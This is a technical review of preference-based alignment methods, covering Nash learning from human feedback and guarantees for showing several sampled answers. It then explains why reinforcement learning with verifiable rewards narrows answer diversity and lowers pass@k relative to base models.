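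## What if people disagree about which answer is best?

A reward model gives each answer one score, as if everyone agreed on how good it was. But people often disagree, for example about how blunt advice should be. Showing several answers could serve more users than any single answer could, because each user could pick the one that suits them. This only works if the policy writes answers for more than one kind of user.

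### A game between two policies

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model. It takes a prompt and two answers and estimates P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first answer to the second. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) then treats training as a game. Two players each choose a policy, each policy writes one answer, and a player's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its answer. If the answers are identical, each gets half a win. NLHF looks for the policy with the best worst case:

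π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ]

When both players use π*, they are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by switching policies while the other keeps π*. The players have the same options and their payoffs add up to 1, so neither has an advantage. Therefore, π* wins at least half the time against any policy that gives one answer.

A preference model can represent cyclic preferences, which a reward score cannot. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds of users then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. In a similar example, Munos and colleagues show that RLHF would pick one answer and could switch to another after a tiny change in the mix of users, while the equilibrium would hardly change.

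Extra samples from the NLHF policy help in this case. A rival policy that always gives A beats a single sample for a third of users, but it beats both of two samples only 19% of the time and all of ten samples less than 1% of the time.

### A 60/40 split

Cai and Zheng study a setting where the model shows k answers and the user keeps their favorite. They call a policy (k, f(k))-robustly aligned if, for every prompt and every rival policy that gives one answer, a random user has at least an f(k) probability of finding one of the k answers as good as the rival's or better. For a single answer, NLHF achieves f(1) = 1/2, the best guarantee any method can give in general.

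Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. NLHF always outputs A because the majority prefers it. Extra copies of A don't help users who prefer B, so the policy scores 0.6 against a rival that outputs B, no matter how many samples k it draws. In Cai and Zheng's general version, a fraction 1/2 + ε of users, just over half, prefer A. NLHF still always outputs A, so k samples guarantee a score of only 1/2 + ε for any k.

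A policy that says A with probability p can do much better with two samples. It loses to a rival saying B only if the user prefers B and both samples are A, which has probability 0.4p². It loses to a rival saying A with probability 0.6(1 − p)². Both probabilities are about 0.12 when p is about 0.55, so the policy then has about a 0.88 probability of not losing, whichever answer the rival gives.

This is a guarantee against the worst rival, whereas the earlier example of a model 60% sure of an answer was about average success. A guarantee of 88% doesn't mean that 88% of users see their favourite. With p = 0.55, two samples include the user's favourite 76% of the time, compared with 60% for a policy that always gives A.

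The size of the gain depends on how ties count. Cai and Zheng give the model the win when its best answer matches the rival's. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead breaks ties at random among all the copies of the user's favourite answer. With two samples, the best policy under that rule outputs A 80% of the time and guarantees a win rate of exactly two-thirds.

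| Answers shown (k) | Guarantee if always saying A | Best guarantee, ties count as wins | Best guarantee, ties broken at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% (50% with random ties) | 76% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 88% | 67% |
| 3 | 60% | 94% | 75% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.95% | 91% |

NLHF falls behind under both rules, by 28 points under one and 7 under the other when there are two answers. The first row also shows a slip in Cai and Zheng's argument. They define the NLHF game with ties as wins, but under that definition the best policy for one answer would give A only 60% of the time. NLHF always gives A when a tie counts as half a win, which is how Munos and colleagues define it.

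### How often does NLHF settle on one answer?

The 60/40 case shows that NLHF can waste every sample after the first, but not how often this happens. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that NLHF gives a single answer exactly when a majority prefers that answer to each of the others. Voting theorists call such an answer a Condorcet winner.

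Liu and colleagues also argue that Condorcet winners should be rare. They assume that each person ranks n answers at random, with some rankings more likely than others, but only within fixed limits. As n grows, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero, roughly as 1/√n with three people and as 1/n with an even number. Under these assumptions, NLHF would nearly always mix several answers.

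Real preferences are probably less random than that. People would agree that many of the answers a model could write are bad, which leaves fewer serious contenders. Neither theorem shows how often one answer has majority support against all the others, so that has to be measured.

Both results also leave out the KL penalty, which NLHF normally includes. In the 60/40 example, if the reference model gives A and B equally often and the penalty has weight β, the equilibrium policy gives A exp(0.1/β) times as often as B. With β = 0.1, it gives A 73% of the time and, counting ties as wins, its guarantee is 79% for two samples and 98% for ten. With β = 0.01, it gives A more than 99.99% of the time. A moderate penalty can therefore preserve most of the benefit of sampling, but only if the reference model's answers are already varied.

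### One answer against k others

To get a guarantee that improves with k, Cai and Zheng change the game to have k + 1 players, each of whom chooses a policy and submits one answer. A player wins if the user strictly prefers its answer to all k of the others. With k = 1, this is a contest between two answers, as in NLHF. With a larger k, a player who repeats a popular answer will often tie with another player, so neither wins, and a player can do better by offering an answer that suits a minority.

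The game always has a symmetric equilibrium, in which every player uses the same policy π*. A short argument shows that k samples from π* achieve the guarantee k/(k + 1):

1. If all k + 1 players draw their answers from π*, each has the same chance of winning. At most one can win, so that chance is at most 1/(k + 1).
2. At an equilibrium, no player can do better by switching. So no rival policy can beat k samples from π* with probability above 1/(k + 1).
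3. Whenever the rival doesn't strictly beat all k samples, at least one of them is as good as the rival's answer for that user. This happens with probability at least k/(k + 1).

The guarantee is therefore 67% for two sampled answers, 80% for four and 91% for ten. In the 60/40 example, the equilibrium policy for k = 2 outputs A 55% of the time. Its guarantee is higher than 67% because there are only two possible answers, so the samples often include the rival's answer.

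No method can promise more than this in general. Suppose there are m possible answers and every ranking of them is equally common among users. A rival answer that isn't among the k shown is the user's favourite of the k + 1 with probability at least 1/(k + 1). Any policy shows some answer at most k/m of the time, and a rival that always gives that answer holds the policy to at most

k/(k + 1) · (1 + 1/m)

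When m is large, this is almost exactly k/(k + 1). The limit applies even to a model that writes all k answers together and can coordinate them.

The theorems also cover the Plackett–Luce model, in which an answer's chance of winning is proportional to its weight. Under this model, each copy of an answer counts as a new chance to win, so two copies of A beat one copy of an equally good B two-thirds of the time. A policy could therefore reach a win rate of k/(k + 1) just by repeating one answer k times. Fixed rankings are more realistic for a user who reads the same text twice, and the failure of NLHF appears in that setting.

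A policy can also reach the guarantee without being an equilibrium. If 90% of users prefer A, always answering A meets the k/(k + 1) guarantee as long as the user sees no more than nine answers (k ≤ 9). The loss from NLHF is therefore serious only when the majority is small or the user sees many answers.

### Different numbers of answers

Cai and Zheng prove that a policy with the guarantee for k answers still guarantees at least j/(k + 1) when the user sees only j of them, for j up to k. A policy for four answers therefore guarantees only 20% to someone who asks once, while NLHF guarantees 50%. The j/(k + 1) figure is a lower limit, and the actual loss can be small. In the 60/40 example, a single answer from the policy for k = 2 wins at least 45.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

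Drawing more than k answers never lowers the guarantee, but it might not raise it. If exactly k/(k + 1) of users prefer A, a policy that always answers A meets the guarantee for k, but further samples add nothing. In the 60/40 example, however, drawing ten samples from the mixed policy for k = 2 raises the guarantee to 99.9%.

The rival may also show several answers. If it draws ℓ independent samples from a policy of its own, some policy guarantees

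k/(k + ℓ)

and nothing higher is possible in general. The policy comes from a two-player game in which one side draws k answers and the other draws ℓ. A rival that coordinates its ℓ answers is harder to resist. Against such a rival, Cai and Zheng can prove only (k + 1 − ℓ)/(k + 1), using the policy from the (k + 1)-player game. With four answers on each side, the guarantees are 50% against independent samples and 20% against coordinated ones. The proven upper limit is 50% in both cases, so the true value for coordinated rivals is unknown.

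### The link to choosing a committee

Voting theorists have studied a closely related problem, with voters in place of users and candidates in place of answers. A Condorcet winning set is a committee such that, for every candidate, fewer than half of voters prefer that candidate to every committee member. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, credit the idea to Elkind, Lang and Saffidine.

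A set of candidates is a Condorcet winning set if there is no other candidate whom most voters prefer to every member of the set. A Condorcet winner is such a set with one member, but some elections don't have one. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) proved that six members are always enough, and *A few good choices* (2025) reduced the number to five. Nobody yet knows whether the worst case needs three, four or five, according to *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (2026).

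These results concern a fixed committee. A random one can give a stronger guarantee, because the rival answer must be chosen before the committee is drawn and the guarantee is an average over draws. This is why NLHF needs only one random answer to ensure that, on average, no more than half of voters prefer any given rival, while a fixed list may need as many as five answers. For larger fixed committees, *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs* (2026) gives the best known bound: with k members, at most about 4.91/k of voters prefer an outsider to every member. With 20 members, that is about 25% of voters, compared with 1/21, or about 5%, for a random committee.

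Voting theorists had already shown that a random committee with the k/(k + 1) guarantee always exists, but its members might have to be coordinated. A language model normally draws its answers independently, and independent draws from one distribution are enough for the guarantee. Charikar, Tan and their co-authors proved this for rankings in May 2025 while designing voting rules. Cai and Zheng found the same result separately and learned of the other proof only after the conference version of their paper.

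Charikar and colleagues' proof uses a two-player game in which one side draws k candidates from a distribution and the other draws one. If the first side is unsure which of several distributions to use, blending them into one never lowers its chance of winning, because the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − x)^k, rises more slowly as x, the chance that a single draw succeeds, increases. The game therefore has an equilibrium in which each side uses one fixed distribution. When both sides use the same distribution and ties break at random, the first side wins exactly k/(k + 1) of the time, which fixes the value of the game.

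Charikar and colleagues also give an example where coordinating the two picks helps. Many candidates are arranged in a circle, and each voter starts at a different point and prefers candidates in clockwise order. A random pair of candidates on opposite sides of the circle beats any single rival about three-quarters of the time. Two independent draws can guarantee only two-thirds, because they sometimes land close together. A model that wrote both answers together could reach three-quarters. Cai and Zheng still favour independent draws, because training over whole sets of answers is much harder and separate samples can run in parallel.

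### Can a language model learn this policy?

Cai and Zheng support their case with proofs and report no experiments with language models. Several of the proofs concern self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself. Researchers already had self-play methods that provably reach the equilibrium for k = 1, but there is no general theorem that self-play converges in the (k + 1)-player game for larger k.

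Cai and Zheng prove that if simple gradient updates settle, they have reached a symmetric equilibrium. They also show that a broad class of learning rules gets within ε of the k/(k + 1) guarantee after about 1/ε² rounds. However, the developer must save the policy from every round, pick one of the saved versions at random for each prompt and draw all k answers from it, which would take a lot of computing resources with a large model.

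The two-player game with k answers against ℓ gives a stronger result. If both sides start from the same policy, their gradients are opposites, so they stay identical and one model can play both parts. Cai and Zheng prove that with COMAL, an existing algorithm, the latest policy converges to a solution, so there is no need to keep old versions. Setting ℓ = 1 gives the original k/(k + 1) guarantee. The theorem puts no limit on how long convergence takes, and it assumes that training can adjust the probabilities for each prompt directly, which a neural network with shared parameters can't do.

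In this method, an answer's reward is proportional to how often a group containing it and k − 1 other samples beats the rival's group. A second copy of A therefore earns little when the group already has one. To calculate the reward, the trainer needs to know how the same person would judge several answers, which ordinary comparisons don't provide. If half of users prefer B to A and half prefer C to A, the two halves could be the same people or different people, so the share who would choose A from all three could be anything from zero to a half. Charikar and colleagues point out that an earlier RLHF project collected suitable data by having people rank between four and nine answers at a time.

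### What if users don't choose well?

The theory assumes that each user picks their favourite from the k answers. If users pick at random instead, showing several answers is no better than showing one, and variety makes them less likely to get their favourite. In the 60/40 example with two samples, users who pick at random get their favourite 51% of the time, compared with 60% if the model always gives A. If some users choose carefully and the rest pick at random, the varied policy does better than always giving A once about 36% choose carefully.

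An automatic selector could save users from reading every sample, but it would need information about the user it was choosing for. A selector that followed the majority's preference would pick A whenever either sample was A. Users would get their favourite 56% of the time, which is still worse than always answering A. Cai and Zheng suggest using a small model to predict each user's choice from that user's features and past interactions, and they acknowledge that selection errors would reduce the benefit.

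### Two related methods

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, also train a policy against several opponents at once. They write the objective as one answer competing with a group, but their update rule averages the policy's win rates against each opponent separately. Cai and Zheng point out that the NLHF policy is still an equilibrium under this averaged payoff. If every opponent uses the NLHF policy, the average win rate against them equals the win rate against that policy, which can't exceed one half. So in the 60/40 example, it is still an equilibrium for every policy to always answer A.

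Using past versions of the policy as opponents improved single answers. Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it this way, with a reward model in place of human judges. Its win rate was 52.3% on Arena-Hard and 57.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 48.0% and 56.1% for INPO, the best of the earlier methods they tried. The three main tests scored one answer at a time, so we can't judge from these gains whether sampling several helps. Another version gave each player a different reward model, which introduces real disagreement but loses the convergence guarantee.

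*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) presents Best-of-Nash, a method that works without further training. It draws many answers from an existing model, has a preference model compare every pair, and computes the equilibrium of the two-player game restricted to those answers. It then gives the user one answer drawn from that equilibrium. With 64 samples from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this raised the win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries and from 44.1% to 68.8% on a set of general requests. The tests used 100 prompts per dataset, with another language model as the judge.

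Hosseini and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the result can be from a true equilibrium. The limit grows with one divided by the probability of the model's least likely answer. For long answers, that number is so large that the limit is of little use for free text. The method also needs 2,016 comparisons for 64 answers.

Best-of-Nash uses its samples to find one broadly acceptable answer, so it shares NLHF's weakness when users disagree. If 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B and both are among the samples, it returns A every time. But it leaves the underlying model unchanged, so an application that shows users more than one answer can still include B.

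## Why would rewarding correct answers make a model's answers less varied?

On problems with checkable answers, RLVR gives every correct answer the same reward, however the model reached it, so the reward doesn't favour any method. The model can still end up using fewer methods because of how training collects and uses its samples.

### Common routes pull ahead

RLVR is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just generated. A common route turns up in more samples than a rare one, so it earns more rewards, which makes it more common still. In the simplest case, each possible answer has its own score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The average push that training gives to an answer's score is then proportional to

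π(y | x) · (r(x, y) − average reward)

Suppose a model solves a problem by route A 30% of the time and by route B 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 60%. Both routes earn the same reward, but training reinforces A three times as strongly on average because the model uses it three times as often. The figures below come from applying these average updates in very small steps.

| Chance of a correct answer | Route A | Route B | Ratio of A to B |
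|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 30% | 10% | 3 to 1 |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 24 to 1 |

As in RLHF, the best policy under a KL penalty would keep the ratio at 3 to 1. Without the penalty, every split between A and B is equally good once the model is always right. The narrowing in this example therefore comes from how training updates the model rather than from the training objective.

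Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove a related result for a simplified path-finding task. Without a KL penalty, the policy on average never moves closer to an even spread over the valid steps, even after it has stopped making mistakes. They also trained a very small transformer to find paths between pairs of points in a 100-point network. After reaching 100% accuracy on the training pairs, it kept losing variety until it gave only one path per pair, while its accuracy on new pairs began to fall. Their algorithm rewards every correct path even when all the samples are correct. GRPO gives no training signal in that case, so this late loss of variety should be weaker with GRPO.

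Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* that, during RLVR, larger models increasingly concentrated on answers that were already likely under their base models.

### Rare successes go unseen

Real training can't follow the average update because it samples only a few answers per problem. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of rollout groups of eight contain a success. GRPO gives a lone success among eight a large advantage, about +2.6, but the other 92% of groups contain only wrong answers and provide no signal. Over twenty passes through the training data, the model would have an 80% chance of at least one success, if training on other problems didn't lower its 1% success rate first.

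A group of samples can also miss a rare route on a problem that the model often solves. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove that missing rare routes favours common ones, even with a KL penalty. In their model, a verifier checks a fixed set of samples from the base model. Correct answers in the set get a reward of 1, and everything else gets 0, including correct answers missing from the set. Correct answers that the base model gives more often are more likely to be in the set, so they are more likely to gain probability.

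Gai and colleagues also describe a "reinforcement bias", in which each correct answer gains probability in proportion to its original probability when training accounts for all of them. But this leaves the relative shares of the correct answers unchanged, so in this model, correct answers lose variety only because sampling misses some of them.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the policy without including a particular rare route. Let μ be the chance that an answer is correct, τ the chance that it is correct by the rare route, and N the group size. GRPO needs both right and wrong answers in a group, so the probability is

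(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

Here (1 − τ)^N is the chance that no answer uses the rare route. The subtracted terms exclude groups that are entirely correct or entirely wrong. The table gives the resulting probability for μ = 50% and τ = 1%. It also gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks after training Qwen2.5-7B, a plain pretrained model, with different group sizes.

| Group size | Chance of an update that misses the rare route | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
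|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| 2 | 49% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 84% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 92% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 85% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 72% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Small groups often contain only right or only wrong answers and so change nothing, while very large groups usually include the rare route. The risk and the measured loss both peak at groups of eight, but this match means little because the values of μ and τ are only illustrative. Real routes have many different probabilities, which change during training.

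When a group of sampled answers misses a correct one, training can shift probability from it to the correct answers that were sampled. Plyusov and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the missed answers can lose probability even while the total for correct answers rises. They also simulated a policy with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct answers rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it ended up concentrated on a small share of them.

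F-GRPO, a proposed remedy, multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − share correct)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5. In a group of eight answers, this factor is 0.94 when one is correct and 0.35 when seven are. With groups of eight, F-GRPO scored 38.6% on pass@1 and 70.3% on pass@256. Its pass@256 was about the same as that of GRPO with groups of 32. Across nine combinations of model and algorithm, F-GRPO raised pass@256 on mathematics by 3.9 points on average and never lowered pass@1.

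Much of this gain may come from smaller updates. Ordinary GRPO with a lower learning rate reached 37.8% and 69.2%, recovering about five of the six points of pass@256. Missed routes also can't be the whole explanation. In a maze experiment, each maze had only one answer that counted as correct, so there were no alternative routes to lose, yet pass@k still dropped during training. That loss must have come from some mazes improving while others got worse.

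### Most updates go to problems already solved

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, ask which updates can still raise pass@k. They call training on a problem overtraining once it can add almost nothing more to the chosen measure. For pass@256, a problem reaches that point very early. If the model's true success rate on a problem is 1/8, the chance that it fails all 256 attempts is (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion.

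Eight answers give only a rough estimate of the success rate, though. A model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem will occasionally solve it in eight tries, but its pass@256 is only 23%. A model with a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 tries still has an 87% chance of failing all of the first eight. Problems with no observed success are therefore a mixture of unsolved problems and ones the model can already solve with enough tries.

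Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained mathematics model, for 20 passes through about 7,500 MATH problems, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. The share of problems with at least seven of the eight answers correct rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the later training went to problems the model almost always solved.

After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but pass@1 on held-out MATH problems stayed at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

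Despite this decline, the trained model solved some problems that the base model could not. The base model failed to solve 265 of the 976 held-out problems in 256 tries each. After two passes of training, the model solved 70 of those 265, and after twenty it solved 38. But by then it also failed to solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that rarely solves a problem may solve it once in one set of 256 samples and never in the next. A change between zero and five successes is less likely to be chance, with a probability of about 3% if the success rate stayed the same. Only 3 of the 38 gains had at least five successes after training, while 32 of the 152 losses had at least five before it. The evidence for losses is therefore stronger than the evidence for new abilities.

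Chen and colleagues then grouped the problems by number of successes and trained a separate model on each group. Training on problems with no observed success raised pass@256 above the base model's on both hard benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the drop was larger for easier problems.

They take this as evidence that RLVR can extend what a model can solve. However, when every answer in a group is wrong, the model has no correct answer to learn from. GRPO doesn't use such a group, but their algorithm does, by making the wrong answers less likely. The improvement could come from shifting probability from common mistakes to other answers, without the model learning any new method.

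Studies differ on where that probability goes. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that learning from wrong answers encourages exploration, while learning from correct ones sharpens existing patterns. Nguyen and colleagues point out that making one wrong answer less likely mostly raises the probability of whichever other answers are already likely, including wrong ones. Both can happen, because penalising the most common mistake spreads probability out, while penalising a rare one can concentrate it further.

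### Bayesian Boundary Gating

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which weights each problem by how much it could still add to pass@k. They first treat every success rate p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, then update this belief using the eight observed answers. The weight is k(1 − p)^(k−1), the rate at which pass@k rises with p, averaged over the updated belief about p.

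With k = 256, about 97% of the weight would go to problems with no observed success. The main experiments used k = 16, giving relative weights of 67%, 23%, 7% and 2% to problems with zero, one, two and three successes. Problems with four or more receive no updates. BBG builds on W-RF, a method that gives correct answers less weight so that training relies more on wrong ones. Each cell below shows pass@1, then pass@256.

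| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% / 96.2% | 28.5% / 78.5% | 24.4% / 80.9% | 7.4% / 53.3% |
| W-RF, 20 passes | 76.5% / 94.4% | 38.5% / 73.7% | 38.9% / 77.9% | 9.7% / 53.3% |
| W-RF, 5 passes | 74.0% / 96.6% | 36.3% / 77.4% | 36.0% / 79.4% | 9.1% / 53.3% |
| BBG | 75.6% / 96.6% | 37.1% / 78.5% | 37.1% / 81.1% | 9.9% / 63.3% |

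BBG mostly keeps pass@256 at the base model's level instead of raising it. The exception is AIME 2025, where it gains ten points, or three problems out of thirty. Stopping W-RF after five passes gives much of the same benefit with less training. All the results come from single runs of one 7-billion-parameter model, so differences of about a point between methods may be noise.

### How training on one problem can hurt another

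Overtraining explains why an update on a solved problem can't improve pass@256, but not why the update does harm. The harm appears on other problems, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. On the training problem itself, concentrating on one route does no harm as long as that route works.

Nguyen and colleagues derive how a small update on answer y to problem x changes the probability of answer y′ to problem x′:

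change in log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η · A(x, y) · K

Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of the first answer, and K measures how similarly the two answers depend on the parameters. If K is negative, making one correct answer more likely makes the other less likely. The formula holds for any small enough update, but only experiments can show how often K is negative.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) tested for this effect by counting how many training questions a model had solved at least once during GRPO, and how many the unchanged base model solved with the same number of samples. If questions didn't affect one another, GRPO should not fall behind, because an unsolved question gives no correctness signal and so the model's behaviour on it would stay the same. GRPO was ahead at first, but eventually it had solved fewer questions than the base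 model. It also produced fewer distinct final answers to the questions it hadn't solved. The result held for both Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, which had only been pretrained, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions.

*ReSI-Math* (2026) reports a more extreme case from training on one problem at a time. Relearning one problem raised the model's success on it from 11 of 16 samples to all 16, but success on a related family of problems that the model had already mastered fell from 64 of 64 to 23 of 64. Training on easy problems can also hold back progress on hard ones without making the model worse at them. In *POPE* (2026), a model trained on an easy problem and an unrelated hard one together improved on the easy one but stalled on the hard one.

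A habit shared across problems can spread in the same way. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studied models that reward themselves without known solutions, and found that removing a direction of change shared by all problems prevented collapse. The result may not carry over fully to training with a verifier, because wrong answers then earn no reward.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a case in which losing one way of solving problems seems to have hurt performance on new problems. Qwen2.5-Math models can solve problems by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, and the models gradually stopped using code. But code had initially been more accurate on the Minerva benchmark. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@1 on Minerva still rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, while pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%.

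If a model can't tell which route a new problem needs, it does better over many tries by using both, as in the earlier question with two possible answers. The shift away from code fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody trained a matching model that kept using code.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that pass@128 fell most when correct answers that an earlier version of the model had produced became less likely. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fall in the probability of correct answers is nearly the same thing as a fall in pass@k.

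### Falling entropy

Researchers often track variety using entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over its options. Entropy is high when many next tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is nearly certain. In theory, it falls when the tokens that lead to reward are the ones the model already gives high probability. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested this relationship and found only weak correlations in real training runs, possibly because the theory assumes a simpler method of updating the parameters than the one used in practice.

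*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an approximate rule in which average reward equals b − a · exp(entropy), for constants a and b, so higher reward goes with lower entropy. The derivation assumes a particular learning-rate schedule and a final policy that is always correct.

Entropy falls when a model drops wrong answers as well as when it loses variety among correct ones, so lower entropy is not always a loss. Gai and colleagues found that rewarding entropy helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many valid solutions, but hurt on MATH problems, which have fewer. Penalising entropy had the opposite effect.

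### What the KL penalty can and can't prevent

A KL penalty stays small when a policy drops a rare route, because it averages over the policy's own answers, which no longer include that route. If the reference model uses a route for 10% of its answers, a policy that drops it and keeps the other routes in the same proportions has a KL divergence of only 0.11. Averaging over the reference model's answers instead would make the divergence infinite.

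Experiments have given mixed results on how much the usual penalty helps. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), pass@k fell with and without the penalty, and models solved only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. But when Plyusov and colleagues added a tuned penalty to GRPO, pass@256 rose from 64.1% to 72.0% and pass@1 barely changed. Wang and colleagues found that a stronger penalty preserved more paths but lowered accuracy on the training problems.

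Differences in code may explain part of the disagreement. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that several common implementations don't produce the intended update. Song and colleagues note that the version in their GRPO code actually pushes the policy to cover the base model's answers. Their models still lost variety, so even a penalty in the more protective direction doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its rare routes.

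## Do trained models solve fewer problems than their base models, given enough tries?

If reinforcement learning drops rare routes to correct answers, a base model should catch up with its trained version, and may overtake it, as both get more tries. The DeepSeekMath team noticed this pattern while developing GRPO, but only with one instruction-tuned model on two mathematics benchmarks. Yue and colleagues tested it much more widely, in a paper that was a runner-up for best paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025.

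### The main comparison

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared models that other groups had trained with RLVR to the pretrained models they started from. Most of the trained models came from the SimpleRLZoo project, which had used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The tests ranged from grade-school arithmetic to AIME 2024, a set of thirty hard problems from an American high-school competition.

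For programming, they used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that already followed instructions and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. For geometry and other problems with pictures, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images.

Each mathematics model answered every problem between 128 and 1,024 times, depending on the benchmark, at a temperature of 0.6 and with up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The prompts for the pretrained models included no worked examples, although such examples usually help these models produce answers in the right format. Leaving them out probably made the pretrained models look slightly worse than they are.

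The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, two other trained models, Oat-Zero and DAPO, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but fell behind at larger k. The programming and picture problems showed the same pattern.

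### Which problems changed

With 1,024 tries at each AIME 2024 problem, the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 23 of the 30. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the pretrained model also solved. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, each model had 128 tries at each problem. The pretrained model solved 18 problems that the trained version didn't, and the trained version solved 5 that the pretrained model didn't.

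When Yue and colleagues gave the pretrained model 1,024 tries at those five problems, it solved all of them. They describe this extra test only for the pretrained model. The trained model might also have solved some of the 18 with eight times as many tries, so the result doesn't show that one model's abilities contain the other's.

Success rates on Minerva show how a model can improve on average and still lose coverage. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems nearly every time and fewer problems 10% or 20% of the time, but there were also more problems it never solved.

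Yue and colleagues also asked whether the trained model's reasoning was new. They took 16 of its answers to each of two AIME problems and calculated their perplexity under the pretrained model. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and it rises as the model's average log-probability per token falls. These answers were about as predictable to the pretrained model as the more predictable of its own answers, and the trained model's answers became more predictable as training went on.

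This suggests that training mostly favoured kinds of text the pretrained model already tended to write. But it can't rule out a new idea at a single step, because perplexity averages over the whole answer. In a 1,000-token answer, one token that the pretrained model gave a one-in-a-million chance would raise the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

### Longer training and other settings

To study training itself, Yue and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. They kept another 821 for testing and used MATH500 as a second test. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@256.

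| GRPO steps | Training problems | Held-out Omni-MATH problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% between steps 150 and 450, while pass@256 fell by two points. On the held-out problems, the same 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. The first 150 steps had raised held-out pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8 points.

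Each step used 256 problems, so the model had gone through the training set about 19 times by step 150 and about 58 times by step 450. Most of the narrowing therefore came late, from repeating the same small set of problems. On MATH500, pass@256 was one point higher at step 150 than before training.

The choice of algorithm mattered little. Yue and colleagues ran six algorithms (GRPO, PPO, RLOO, ReMax, Reinforce++ and DAPO) on the same problems with the same software. On the held-out Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 ranged from 23.8% to 28.1% and pass@256 from 67.0% to 69.7%. Three of the six scored slightly above the pretrained model's pass@256 of 69.1%, and all six scored slightly above the pretrained model on MATH500. The GRPO result is from step 150, before most of its decline.

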